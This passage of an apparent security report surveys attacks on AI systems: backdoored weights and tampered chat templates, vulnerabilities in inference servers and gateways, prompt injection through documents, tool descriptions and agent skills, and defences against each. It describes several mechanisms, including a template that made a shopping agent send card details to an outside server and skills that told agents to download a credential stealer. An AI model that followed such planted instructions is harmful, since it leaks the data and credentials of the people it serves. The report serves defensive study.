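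Egashira and colleagues also tried adding small random changes to the weights before conversion, so that fewer of them would round to the values the attacker intended. The right amount restored the original level of security with little harm to the model, but that amount differed between models. Further fine-tuning before conversion also changes the weights, so it might disrupt the attack in a similar way. The main experiments converted the published models directly, so they don't show how much fine-tuning would be enough.

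### Tampered chat templates

The easiest of these attacks requires no training and leaves the developer's weights unchanged. As in one of the Hugging Face campaigns described earlier, the attacker edits the chat template so that it adds a hidden instruction when the user's message contains a certain phrase.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack on 18 models from seven families. In one experiment, the trigger was a polite request for a precise answer, which users might type on their own. It activated a hidden instruction to give plausible but false answers. With both the tampered template and the trigger phrase, average accuracy on factual questions fell from about 90% to 15%. Either one alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that places the attacker's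 instructions in the system prompt, the high-priority text that sets a model's general behaviour.

The effects were more serious when the model could use tools. Fogel and colleagues gave a tampered model to an agent that shops online. In all four trials that reached a payment form, the agent sent the customer's made-up card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three other trials, it never reached a payment form and sent nothing. On a standard set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded in 61% and 69% of cases with two models but 19% with a third, partly because that model often ran out of space for its reasoning before acting.

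The attacker only had to publish a modified file that somebody would download. Attackers have this opportunity because model developers usually release full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the GGUF files that many people run. The backdoor is in the template, so it survives fine-tuning of the weights unless the new owner also replaces the template.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded models with tampered templates to Hugging Face, whose scanners did not flag them. However, templates are readable text, and comparing one with the developer's official version reveals the extra lines. Many organisations change templates for good reasons, so a hub that flagged every difference would produce many false alarms. Software that looks for suspicious combinations of commands would have caught the researchers' templates, but an attacker can disguise the commands.

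Human review of chat templates may be practical. In April 2026 Hugging Face had about 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 different chat templates. At five minutes each, one person could read them all in about 260 hours, and after that only new ones would need review.

### Removing or finding a backdoor without the trigger

A company that suspects a backdoor in a model's weights might train the model further on clean data, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. Clean training weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor. But *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that backdoors could survive standard safety training, and were more likely to do so in larger models. An attacker may even rely on further training. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that fine-tuning activates.

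Finding the trigger would make the problem much easier. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for this purpose in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*. TechRadar's *As adoption grows, confidence in safeguards must rise with it* describes three signs the scanner relies on. A trigger attracts an unusual amount of the model's attention and makes its output less random. Backdoored models also tend to memorise their poisoned training examples and may reproduce parts of them. Inexact versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover every character.

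The scanner gets the model to generate text, then tests recurring phrases as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it found a working trigger in most of the six models that had a backdoor for writing insecure code. The scanner is less suited to triggers that depend on context or have no fixed wording.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a backdoor of this kind, triggered by prompts that showed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This shows that an attacker can make the search much harder by choosing a theme or a style as the trigger, though it doesn't contradict Microsoft's results for fixed phrases.

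Another approach is to monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple detectors scored above 0.99 at recognising when laboratory models with known backdoors were about to misbehave. These detectors don't need to identify the trigger, but they give no warning until somebody uses it. An attacker who knows about the detector could also train the model to evade it.

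Recognising a trigger is also easier than disabling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch to French or German after a trigger, and broke their internal activity down into features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but turning those features off did not necessarily stop the behaviour, which other features controlled.

### Would attackers bother?

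Smith and Ingram think ordinary break-ins are often more practical, which is a serious objection to ranking these attacks highly. Someone who plants a backdoor in a model's weights has to get the victim to choose that model, hope the behaviour survives whatever the victim does to it, and then find a way to profit when the trigger appears. By contrast, the thief behind October's LiteLLM release could try stolen credentials the same day.

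Known cases outside the laboratory fit this objection fairly well. The two template campaigns on Hugging Face used the method that requires the least skill, for the ordinary purpose of getting malware onto computers. The poisoning cases that NIST lists, such as the Tay chatbot, involved systems that kept learning from the public. All the backdoored weights described above came from researchers.

A backdoor still suits some purposes better than stolen credentials do. Lelle's adapter is supposed to protect another system from prompt injection, but anyone who knows its trigger can get past it at any time without breaking into the company that runs it. An attacker who wants to influence many organisations for years might also prefer one poisoned model to hundreds of separate break-ins.

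Defenders of this research can also reply that nobody would notice such an attack. Unlike the malicious code in March's LiteLLM release, a false answer causes no crash, and users already expect some errors. The models that Fogel and colleagues tested got about one factual question in ten wrong even without tampering. When the template contained an instruction to lie, their answers remained fluent. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when he had actually wanted his son to become a priest.

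The strength of this reply depends on the assumed number of backdoored models in use and the chance of exposing each one. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being exposed in a given year, independently of the others. If there are ten, the chance that none is exposed that year is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If there are 100, it is about 0.6%. A year without a discovery would therefore be weak evidence against a handful of carefully hidden backdoors but strong evidence against widespread use. With a 0.5% chance of exposure, however, even 100 backdoors would all stay hidden about 61% of the time, so the argument needs a good estimate of how well people are looking for them.

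## Attacks on inference servers and gateways

Attacks on the software that runs models are much easier to observe than backdoors in weights, because researchers can set up decoy servers and wait for attackers. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity) reports that in 2026 VulnCheck's decoys running Langflow, a visual tool for building AI applications, recorded more than 15,000 successful exploitation attempts.

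### What a running service exposes

An inference server is a program that waits for requests at a network address. Some accept connections only from the machine they run on, while others listen on every network the machine is connected to. If one of those networks is the internet and no firewall blocks the connection, anyone can send a request. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026), a report from the Chinese technology company Tencent, explains that if the server doesn't require a login, outsiders can use its expensive computing time and copy or tamper with its models. On some workflow tools, they can also run their own code.

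An inference server usually has other network addresses besides the one where users send questions. Many servers have a management page for starting jobs or loading models. When a model is too large for one machine, several worker processes each compute part of the answer and also exchange messages over a network.

A gateway needs little computing power but holds more secrets than an inference server. It stores the provider keys, the virtual keys it issues to its own users and usually a database of settings. Its logs can also contain these secrets. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported a fault involving custom guardrails, which are checks that an operator adds to inspect requests. If a guardrail returned the whole request, LiteLLM could write it, including the user's key in readable form, to the spending logs and to the traces that monitoring systems collect. Anyone with access to the monitoring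 system could then have read the key without attacking the gateway.

### Unsafe messages between workers

In *ShadowMQ*, Lumelsky (2025) traces one flaw in these internal messages through several inference engines. The engines used ZeroMQ, a messaging library whose Python version has a function that receives a message and uses pickle to turn it back into a Python object. Like a pickled model file, the message can name any function for the receiving machine to call. The engines didn't check who had sent the message, so an attacker who could deliver one could run code on the server without a malicious model or the address meant for users.

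Lumelsky, who works for the security company Oligo, first noticed this in 2024 in Meta's Llama Stack. He then found nearly identical code in other projects, because developers had copied files from one to another. The vulnerable file in the SGLang engine begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

| Project | Response to the flaw |
|---|---|
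| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Left its old engine unrepaired and made an unaffected one the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | In May 2025, began checking that each message came from someone with a shared secret |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a format for plain data, in June 2025 |
| SGLang | Only incomplete fixes by November 2025 |
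| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research project | No fix by November 2025 |

Copied code also escapes dependency scanners, the usual tool for tracking flaws. A scanner can warn a project's users about a flaw in vLLM if the project installs vLLM as a package, but it gives no warning if the project has copied one of vLLM's files, because it finds no dependency.

The vLLM flaw CVE-2025-30165, which Lumelsky lists as fixed, is fixed only for people who use the new engine. According to OpenCVE's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2025), the maintainers decided not to repair the old engine because the fix was invasive and that engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0. They advised anyone still running it across several machines to use a secure network.

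The flaw also affects only vLLM deployments that run across several machines. *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, explains that the secondary machines connect to a primary one and unpickle what it sends. An attacker therefore has to control the primary machine or imitate its messages. The severity score of 8 out of 10 assumes the attacker is already on a neighbouring network and has some access rights. In a cluster of 50 machines, someone who has compromised the primary could take over the other 49.

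SGLang continued to have this problem. In March 2026 CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reported two more places where SGLang unpickled network messages without requiring a login. Each affected only servers with a particular feature turned on, and version 0.5.10 fixed both. In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described another, in a scheduler that listened on all of the machine's networks by default. At the time, the maintainers had not replied to CERT/CC and no patch was available.

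These flaws are serious, but the evidence for them, unlike the evidence about Ray, is mostly technical. Lumelsky demonstrated the attack on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server and reports no criminal use of it.

### Ray and the missing login

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python work over many machines. Companies use it to train and serve models. A user submits a job and the cluster runs it, and for years Ray did not check who was submitting the job. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) explains that anyone who could reach the management interface could submit a job containing their own commands.

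Ray's developers disputed that this was a flaw. They had designed Ray for closed networks and told users to secure the cluster from outside. That is a reasonable position for a program whose purpose is to run code, but many users exposed their clusters to the internet. Because of the dispute, there was no fix to install, so a company that installed every update was still vulnerable.

Oligo saw criminals exploit the missing login in late 2023 and again in November 2025. In the second campaign, the attackers sent many servers a small job that made any vulnerable server contact an address they controlled. They then used Ray's own scheduling functions to run their software on every machine in a cluster, and used compromised clusters to search for more targets. They mainly wanted to mine cryptocurrency. They set their software to use about 60% of a cluster's capacity, which made the theft less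 obvious to the cluster's owner.

One of the clusters had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent, though the attackers probably earned much less from mining with it. They also stole credentials that gave full access to a company's production database, and used some clusters for denial-of-service attacks. One server gave them access to a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say attackers could have stolen such models but don't show that they did.

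Ray's developers have since added a login. According to the Ray documentation, it was introduced in version 2.52 and uses a token, a secret shared by the cluster and its users. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* rated that version's default 9.3 out of 10 for severity, because operators had to turn the login on themselves. Version 2.59 turns it on by default for local clusters, but one started from the command line when no token exists still runs without a login and only logs a warning. According to the documentation, version 2.61 extends the default to all clusters. The tokens never expire, and Ray sends them unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption.

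A second Ray flaw could affect clusters that were never exposed to the internet. Ray tried to block requests from web browsers, because a malicious page can make a visitor's browser send commands to programs on the visitor's network. *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw* (Paganini, 2026) explains that versions before 2.52.0 recognised browsers by a label beginning with "Mozilla", but a browser can change that label. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed on 17 August 2026 that attackers were using the flaw and gave federal agencies three days to patch Ray or stop running it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*.

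### Langflow

Langflow passes requests to inference servers and gateways and holds keys like theirs, although it is neither. Users build an application by connecting components on a screen, and some components contain Python code that the Langflow server runs.

Langflow lets people without an account run applications that their owner has made public. In versions with the flaw CVE-2026-33017, a visitor could send a modified application containing their own Python code, and the server would run the modified version instead. Langflow's maintainers published an advisory on 17 March 2026, and the cloud security company Sysdig set up decoy servers within hours. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports the first attack 20 hours after the advisory, although nobody had published a working exploit. Less than five hours later, an attacker was copying a decoy's environment variables, where a real server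 would typically keep provider keys and database passwords.

Sysdig recorded attacks from six IP addresses in 48 hours. Four sent identical code within 35 minutes, probably for one operator, and the other two both sent stolen data to the same server. There may have been only two attackers, so this is good evidence that attackers act quickly, but not that there are many of them.

Another flaw, CVE-2026-9198, came from two convenient features of IBM Langflow OSS that were dangerous together. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9198* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that one gave an administrator's token to anyone who asked and the other ran users' code while checking it. Every default installation up to version 1.10.0 was vulnerable. On 6 August, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned in *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026) that attackers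 were using this flaw.

By then attackers had become very interested in Langflow. Reiter and colleagues list 12 exploited flaws, and the first evidence of exploitation for 11 of them dates from 2026. Two of the 11 have CVE numbers from earlier years, so attackers were exploiting old flaws as well as new ones. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws included only six of the 12.

The decoys also showed that attackers with the same access can want different things. One attacker installed remote-control software and ran a program that collected credentials, which took about 20 seconds. Another broke in on 22 April, came back several times, and started mining cryptocurrency five weeks later. In June this attacker switched off the machine's audit log and began to scan for other targets.

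### The SQL injection in LiteLLM's key check

LiteLLM's gateway required a key, but one of its flaws, now known as CVE-2026-42208, was in the code that checked the key. The gateway looks up each caller's key in a database with a query in SQL, the usual database language. Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 inserted whatever the caller sent directly into the text of the query, so a specially written "key" could add commands to it. The attacker needed no valid key because the attack took place before the gateway had accepted or rejected the caller. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* cites the maintainers' explanation that the query did not pass the caller's value as a separate parameter. Since version 1.83.7, the query has passed the value separately, and the database treats it only as data.

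*CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) reports that Sysdig saw the first attempt 36 hours and seven minutes after GitHub added the advisory, on 24 April, to the global database that supplies many automatic warnings. LiteLLM had published the advisory on its own GitHub page almost four days earlier, so an attacker watching that page had more than five days to prepare. The shorter figure applies to a company that depended on automatic warnings.

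The attacker tried to read three tables, which held the gateway's virtual keys, provider credentials and settings. When one table name returned nothing, the attacker tried again with LiteLLM's unusual capitalization. Clark infers that the attacker had read LiteLLM's public source code or had help from a language model. The last request was crude and general-purpose, which suggests an automated tool running through a prepared list.

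Sysdig saw no use of stolen keys afterwards. Clark describes attempts to access sensitive tables through the flaw and says Sysdig did not confirm a compromise, although SecurityWeek reported in its summary that the attackers succeeded.

Clark compares the possible damage to the takeover of a cloud account, since one gateway may hold keys for several providers. Clark notes that the settings table typically includes the master key, which also decrypts the stored provider keys if the operator hasn't set a separate salt key. On a gateway set up this way, this flaw alone could complete both steps of route B in the engineering firm's attack tree.

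Even with a separate salt key, the firm would need to raise its estimates until it installed the fix, because anyone who could reach the gateway could now try to copy the database. If the yearly chance of copying it rose from 10% to 50%, the same as the chance of reaching the administration page, the chance of losing the keys through route B would rise from 1% to 5%, and the total chance of losing them from 7.8% to about 11.6%.

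LiteLLM later fixed another login bypass, which worked only under three specific conditions and required altering the request's Host header, the part that names the website the request is meant for. Because attackers can learn how a flaw works from a public patch, LiteLLM now releases fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry first.

### How many servers are exposed

Internet-wide counts usually come from search engines such as Shodan, which contact huge numbers of addresses and store the replies. A researcher who knows what a reply from Ray looks like can count the addresses that sent such a reply.

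Lumelsky and Elbaz used Shodan to count exposed Ray servers in November 2025. They report over 200,000 in one passage and more than 230,000 in another. They say only a few thousand were exposed when they discovered the first campaign, but they also call the increase tenfold, which would mean about 20,000 were exposed then. Some of the servers are decoys, and the researchers confirmed only an unspecified "portion" as vulnerable or already compromised. The total is therefore a count of addresses that appeared to run Ray, and there could be far fewer victims.

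Lumelsky searched for the bytes that open a ZeroMQ exchange and found thousands of exposed connections. Plenty of software unrelated to AI also uses ZeroMQ, but some of the connections clearly belonged to inference servers in production, though he does not say how many.

VulnCheck used a stricter count for Langflow, including only hosts that are still vulnerable, and found hundreds. Sysdig had argued in March that Langflow's 145,000 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, meant that many servers were exposed. VulnCheck's figure suggests that stars are a poor guide to the number of exposed servers, though some owners may have patched or disconnected theirs in the meantime.

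Decoys can inflate such counts considerably, because one operator can make a single machine answer at hundreds of addresses. Counting only vulnerable servers doesn't remove decoys, because they are designed to look vulnerable. Duplicates can also inflate the counts, since a cloud server that changes its address every ten days may appear three times in a month of records, and a cluster may answer at several addresses. Counts can also be too low, because a cluster of a thousand machines may have only one visible management page, and a scan can't detect a cluster that an attacker could reach through an employee's browser.

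None of these counts gives the proportion of servers that would accept commands without a login. To measure this, a researcher has to request something that only an authorised user should get, which may be illegal in some countries. Without this proportion, a rise in the total may only mean that more people are running Ray, including people who have set up the new login.

### Comparison with ordinary web servers

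Much of this is familiar from website security. SQL injection is one of the oldest attacks on web applications, and criminals have searched for servers without a login for just as long. Trend Micro followed a mining operation that attacked Langflow between 27 March and 15 April 2026. Only the method of entry was new, as the mining software had existed since at least May 2024 and closely resembled a miner from 2019. It killed rival miners and used any SSH keys it found to spread to other machines. Akamai similarly found attackers using an older Langflow flaw to install a variant of Gafgyt, a long-established program for denial-of-service attacks.

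Yang and colleagues argue that the worst risks to AI software tend to be missing authentication, leaked keys and attacks through prompts, and are seldom the injection flaws that web scanners look for. The Ray campaigns support this view, but LiteLLM had a SQL injection flaw, the kind that Yang and colleagues consider untypical.

The case that these flaws are hard to find is more convincing. Many established scanners don't recognise AI software, and those that do can misread its version names. The inference program llama.cpp, for example, uses build numbers such as b7824, which a scanner that expects ordinary version numbers may misinterpret. Sysdig adds that data science teams often install such tools themselves and may patch them less regularly than production systems.

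Attacks are also harder to tell from normal use when a program exists to run other people's code. A website has no reason to run a visitor's Python script, so its developers can forbid it. Ray and Langflow have to run their users' scripts, so the main defence is to control who can use them. Ordinary automation tools have the same problem, including the release pipelines involved in the LiteLLM attacks.

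AI servers also have much more computing power to steal than the ordinary web servers that cryptocurrency miners have long hijacked. An Nvidia A100 graphics processor costs $3 to $4 an hour to rent, or roughly $26,000 to $35,000 for a year of continuous use, and an AI cluster may have hundreds. Provider keys are valuable for a similar reason, as in LLMjacking.

There is much less evidence that attackers steal models from these servers. Like company documents, a private model is harder to sell than a provider key. But the evidence comes largely from decoys and from intruders who left cryptocurrency miners running. A competitor or foreign government that wanted a company's weights would have no reason to break into a decoy, and could copy the files from the real server without leaving anything running.

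## Attacks through prompts, retrieved documents, tools and agent skills

An attacker who can't reach an inference server over the network may still be able to write text that the server's model will process. This kind of attack can't be fixed the way LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw was, because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream.

Special markers show where each part of the stream, such as the system prompt or a tool's result, begins, and developers train models to give the system prompt priority over retrieved documents. But the model learns this priority only from examples, and the software does not enforce it, so well-chosen wording can still lead the model to treat part of a document as an instruction.

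Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define prompt injection as making a model or application treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text as a user. In an indirect injection, the text is inside something the system reads, such as an e-mail, web page, code repository or tool result. Such text acts as a component at inference because someone else wrote it and it can change what the system does.

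### From a planted document to a tool call

In the worked example, the employee who got a confidential budget copied into a ticket could edit the engineering firm's own project page. An outsider could try the same attack. Suppose a contractor maintains the firm's design software, can read helpdesk tickets about it, and wants to know how much the firm is prepared to pay next year. The contractor adds a paragraph to the software's manual that tells any AI assistant reading it to open a ticket that includes the firm's software budget.

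| Step | What happens | Trust boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employee saves the new manual in a shared folder | From another company into the firm's files |
| 2 | The indexing program splits the manual into passages and stores them | From files that people read to data that the assistant reads |
| 3 | A manager asks about software licences, and the index returns the planted passage together with the confidential budget | From the index into the model's input (boundary 10) |
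| 4 | The model follows the passage and requests a ticket containing the budget | From generated text to an action with the manager's rights (boundary 11) |
| 5 | The contractor reads the ticket | From the firm to another company |

The firm's threat model has rows only for steps 3 and 4. It defines the adversary at boundary 10 as anyone who can edit an indexed document, but this contractor has no access to the shared folder and relies on an employee to put the file there. By step 3, nothing in the passage shows that it came from outside. The application could label the passage as external, but the model would process that label as more text.

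### Poisoned retrieval

A typical index stores each passage as a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way and returns the few passages whose numbers are closest. An attacker therefore only needs a planted passage to be among those few for the questions they are targeting. Adding thousands of clean documents on other subjects gives little protection, just as extra clean training data did not weaken the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted.

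A poisoned document can cause harm without containing an instruction. If someone changes a load limit in a manual, the assistant may repeat the wrong figure as fact, and a filter that searches for hidden commands won't detect the change. Other poisoned documents do contain a command, which can stay in the index for a long time. If such a document were retrieved for 40 questions a month and the model had an independent 3% chance of following the command each time, the attack would have about a 70% chance (1 − 0.97⁴⁰) of succeeding at least once that month.

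### What the published success rates count

Attack attempts are probably not independent, judging by the results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to VentureBeat's account of its system card, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%, and safeguards lowered this only to 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, eight would have been enough to reach 79%. The much slower rise suggests that attacks succeeded quickly in some situations and hardly ever in others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

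Other developers report the share of individual attempts that succeed, which gives lower numbers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks on three versions of GPT-5.6, the attacks' average success rates were between 2.94% and 3.77%. These rates come from OpenAI's test environments, so they don't give the probability of a breach in a real deployment.

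The measured success rate of an attack depends on how the runs are judged. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, found that attacks compromised 19.6% of undefended runs according to a language model acting as judge, but 15.4% of the same runs according to a fixed set of checks.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models by hand. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and met conditions for concealing it. About 3.2% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, and the rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Participants could see the whole conversation, which most real attackers cannot.

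### When the attacker adapts

Models have since become more resistant to these attacks. Fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether developers had solved the problem or the attacks were just out of date.

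In each of 100 test scenarios, a model used tools to complete a task for a user, and the last tool's result contained the attacker's text. The attacker wanted the model to take a harmless but unrelated action. In one scenario, the user books a tutor and the attacker tries to make the model record a set of health readings. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the tool the attacker intended with almost exactly the intended details.

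The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent could test 20 versions of the text, see how the model responded, and share notes with the others. The table shows how many scenarios the group broke when the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study.

| Model under attack | Scenarios broken within 150 attempts | Scenarios broken within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
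| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

The results depended heavily on the attacking model. Attacking agents running on any of the three Flash models broke no Gemini 4 Argon scenarios within 150 attempts, so a developer who had tested only with those attackers would have reported perfect resistance. Attackers also did better when they could build on earlier successes. Agents running on Argon broke 66% of the scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash with a fixed list of strategies, but 95% when they started with an empty list and added each successful strategy to it.

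These figures overstate the danger to a typical company in some ways. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the filters that Google normally runs around its Gemini models. A model might also refuse an action that looks harmful when it would have taken one that looks innocent. An attacker who plants a file in a company's index seldom learns why it failed, though they can practise on their own account with the same model. The experiment also inserted the text directly into the tool's result, so it doesn't measure the chance that an index would return a planted document.

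The evidence on defences is less encouraging than the low attack success rates in system cards. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested attacks that alter the user's task instead of replacing it. It compared results with and without spotlighting, which marks untrusted text in the prompt. Spotlighting lowered the success rate from 11.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 20.6% to 18.6% for Sonnet 4, but made almost no difference for DeepSeek V3.1 (23.2% and 22.1%) or Kimi K2.5 (17.4% and 17.5%).

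Defences can also look strong until someone designs an attack against them. Kurakin and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences. Fixed attacks had almost never succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded over 90% of the time. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar for direct attacks meant to extract protected information. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own judgement held for 247 to 277 rounds and then collapsed, so they would have passed a 200-round test. Filtering the model's output prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks. This works for information that must never appear in an answer, but it's less useful against the contractor's attack, because the manager is allowed to see the budget and the leak happens through a ticket.

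A test of Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's filters turned on gives a rough idea of how well a protected service resists attack. Attack agents running on GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, while an older open-source attack succeeded in two. The scenarios, the attacker and the number of attempts all differ from the main experiment, so comparing these results with the table doesn't show how much the filters helped.

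Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection is again first on OWASP's 2026 list, but would not make the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP thinks fewer successful attacks reach public databases because teams work hard to prevent them. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried prompt injection, or if victims had mistaken its effects for an assistant's ordinary errors.

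### Tool descriptions

A tool connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) comes with a name, a plain-language description and a list of the inputs it accepts. The model reads the description to decide when to use the tool. Yang and colleagues explain that the model treats this text as trusted context, so whoever writes it can steer the model.

Suppose the engineering firm adds a parcel-tracking tool made by another company. The tool's description could contain an instruction to include the employee's last few questions with each tracking request, which would send them to the tool's server. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. The description could also contain an instruction to copy every helpdesk ticket to an outside address, which would change how the model uses a tool from a different supplier (tool shadowing). This may work even if the model never calls the parcel tool,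 because applications commonly load the descriptions of all connected tools at the start.

In a third version, called a rug pull, the supplier changes the tool's description after the firm has approved it. The server sends the description when the application connects, so the firm may have no stored file to compare with the new one. Reviewing the tool's source code may not help either, because the code can work correctly while the description misdirects the model.

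### The start command in the MCP software kit

Tool servers have ordinary software flaws as well. According to PolicyLayer's *MCP STDIO Command Injection*, the security company OX Security disclosed a problem on 15 April 2026 in the official MCP software kits, which Anthropic maintains. When an application runs a tool server as a separate program on the same machine, the kit starts the server by running a command from the application's configuration. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that the kit runs any command. If the command doesn't start a working tool server, the kit returns an error, but only after running it.

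This is harmless if the developers write the configuration themselves, but dangerous if an application lets users or strangers change it. The website of Letta, a platform for building agents, offered users only tool servers on other machines. Letta's server also accepted local ones, however, and the researchers ran commands on it by altering a request. Flowise, another platform, allowed only certain programs in the command, but the researchers got past this check by using a permitted program that could start others.

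Injected text led to the same result in the coding tool Windsurf, whose agent could edit the file that lists its tool servers. In the researchers' demonstration, instructions on a web page made the agent add an entry to this file, and Windsurf then ran the command in that entry without asking the user. The attacker only had to get the agent to read the page and needed no other access to the user's machine.

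Anthropic called the kit's behaviour expected and declined to change the protocol. It has a fair argument, since the function is meant to start programs. But OX Security had asked only for a fixed list of permitted commands, or a setting with an alarming name that developers would have to turn on. The dispute resembles the one over Ray's missing login, where a defensible design also left many users exposed.

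The size of the problem is harder to judge. OX Security cites more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers, but many of those downloads must belong to applications that start only their own tools. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, considers the technical finding narrower than the headline suggests. The researchers also give a more concrete figure, 915 publicly reachable Langflow servers found through Shodan. Langflow let visitors without an account set the command.

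OX Security also submitted a malicious test entry to eleven marketplaces for MCP tools, and nine accepted it, according to the software company Box. This is good evidence that most of those marketplaces checked little before publishing, but it doesn't show how many of their existing tools are malicious.

### Skills, which mix instructions with code

An agent skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions and often scripts and data. A user installs one by copying the folder to where the agent looks for skills. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness* that the skill then works inside the agent's existing session, with the files, network access and credentials the agent already has. Installing it grants the agent no new privileges, but it lets a stranger's text direct how the agent uses the privileges it already has. Unit 42, a threat research group at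 Palo Alto Networks, notes that a malicious skill therefore doesn't need a conventional exploit.

A skill can list the tools it uses. In at least one major agent, this list removes the confirmation prompts for those tools and leaves all the others available, though many users would take it for a set of limits. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and found evidence that half could run operating-system commands, 31% could send data over a network and 13% could reach credentials. Only 770 skills listed any tools, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do.

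Most of these skills are probably harmless. For example, a skill for publishing software has to run commands. The figures show what an attacker would gain by taking over a skill, and users see almost none of this when they install one.

### The cloned Paperclip skills

In July 2026 an attacker exploited this trust by copying genuine skills and changing the copies later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the attack, which imitated an AI tool called Paperclip. On 2 July the attacker copied Paperclip's public source code, including its skills, to an account with almost the same name. By 5 July the copies had appeared on skills.sh, a skill marketplace run by Vercel. They were then still identical to the originals, so a check of the skills themselves would have found nothing wrong.

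On 11 July the attacker added a malicious setup guide. The main skill files still described normal tasks and told the agent to open the guide only if Paperclip was missing. The guide told the agent to download and run a script from the attacker's server, and described this as part of the supported installation. The script searched more than 100 locations for passwords, keys and cloud credentials. Because the skills referred to one another, an agent using a harmless-looking skill could also reach the guide.

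The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI. Others discovered the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, while the skills stayed up for about three weeks. One likely reason is that the packages contained the stealer itself, whereas the skills contained only instructions for fetching it. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and their repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs, but this did not delete copies on users' machines.

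By 2 August the marketplace's counters for several related skills showed nearly 300,000 installs each, which Zenity Labs added up to more than 1.7 million. The counters record installs, not separate users. If everyone had installed the same six skills together, the total would represent about 283,000 installations of the set. Some installs may have been automated, since one skill showed 2,264 three days after the attacker created the account. An installed skill did no harm until the agent opened the setup guide or installed the fake Paperclip, and nobody knows how many people lost credentials.

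Zenity Labs ran these skills in a controlled environment and watched them collect credentials, so the evidence that they are malicious is much stronger than the evidence for the number of victims. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty names that someone had apparently reserved for later attacks.

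### How many skills are malicious

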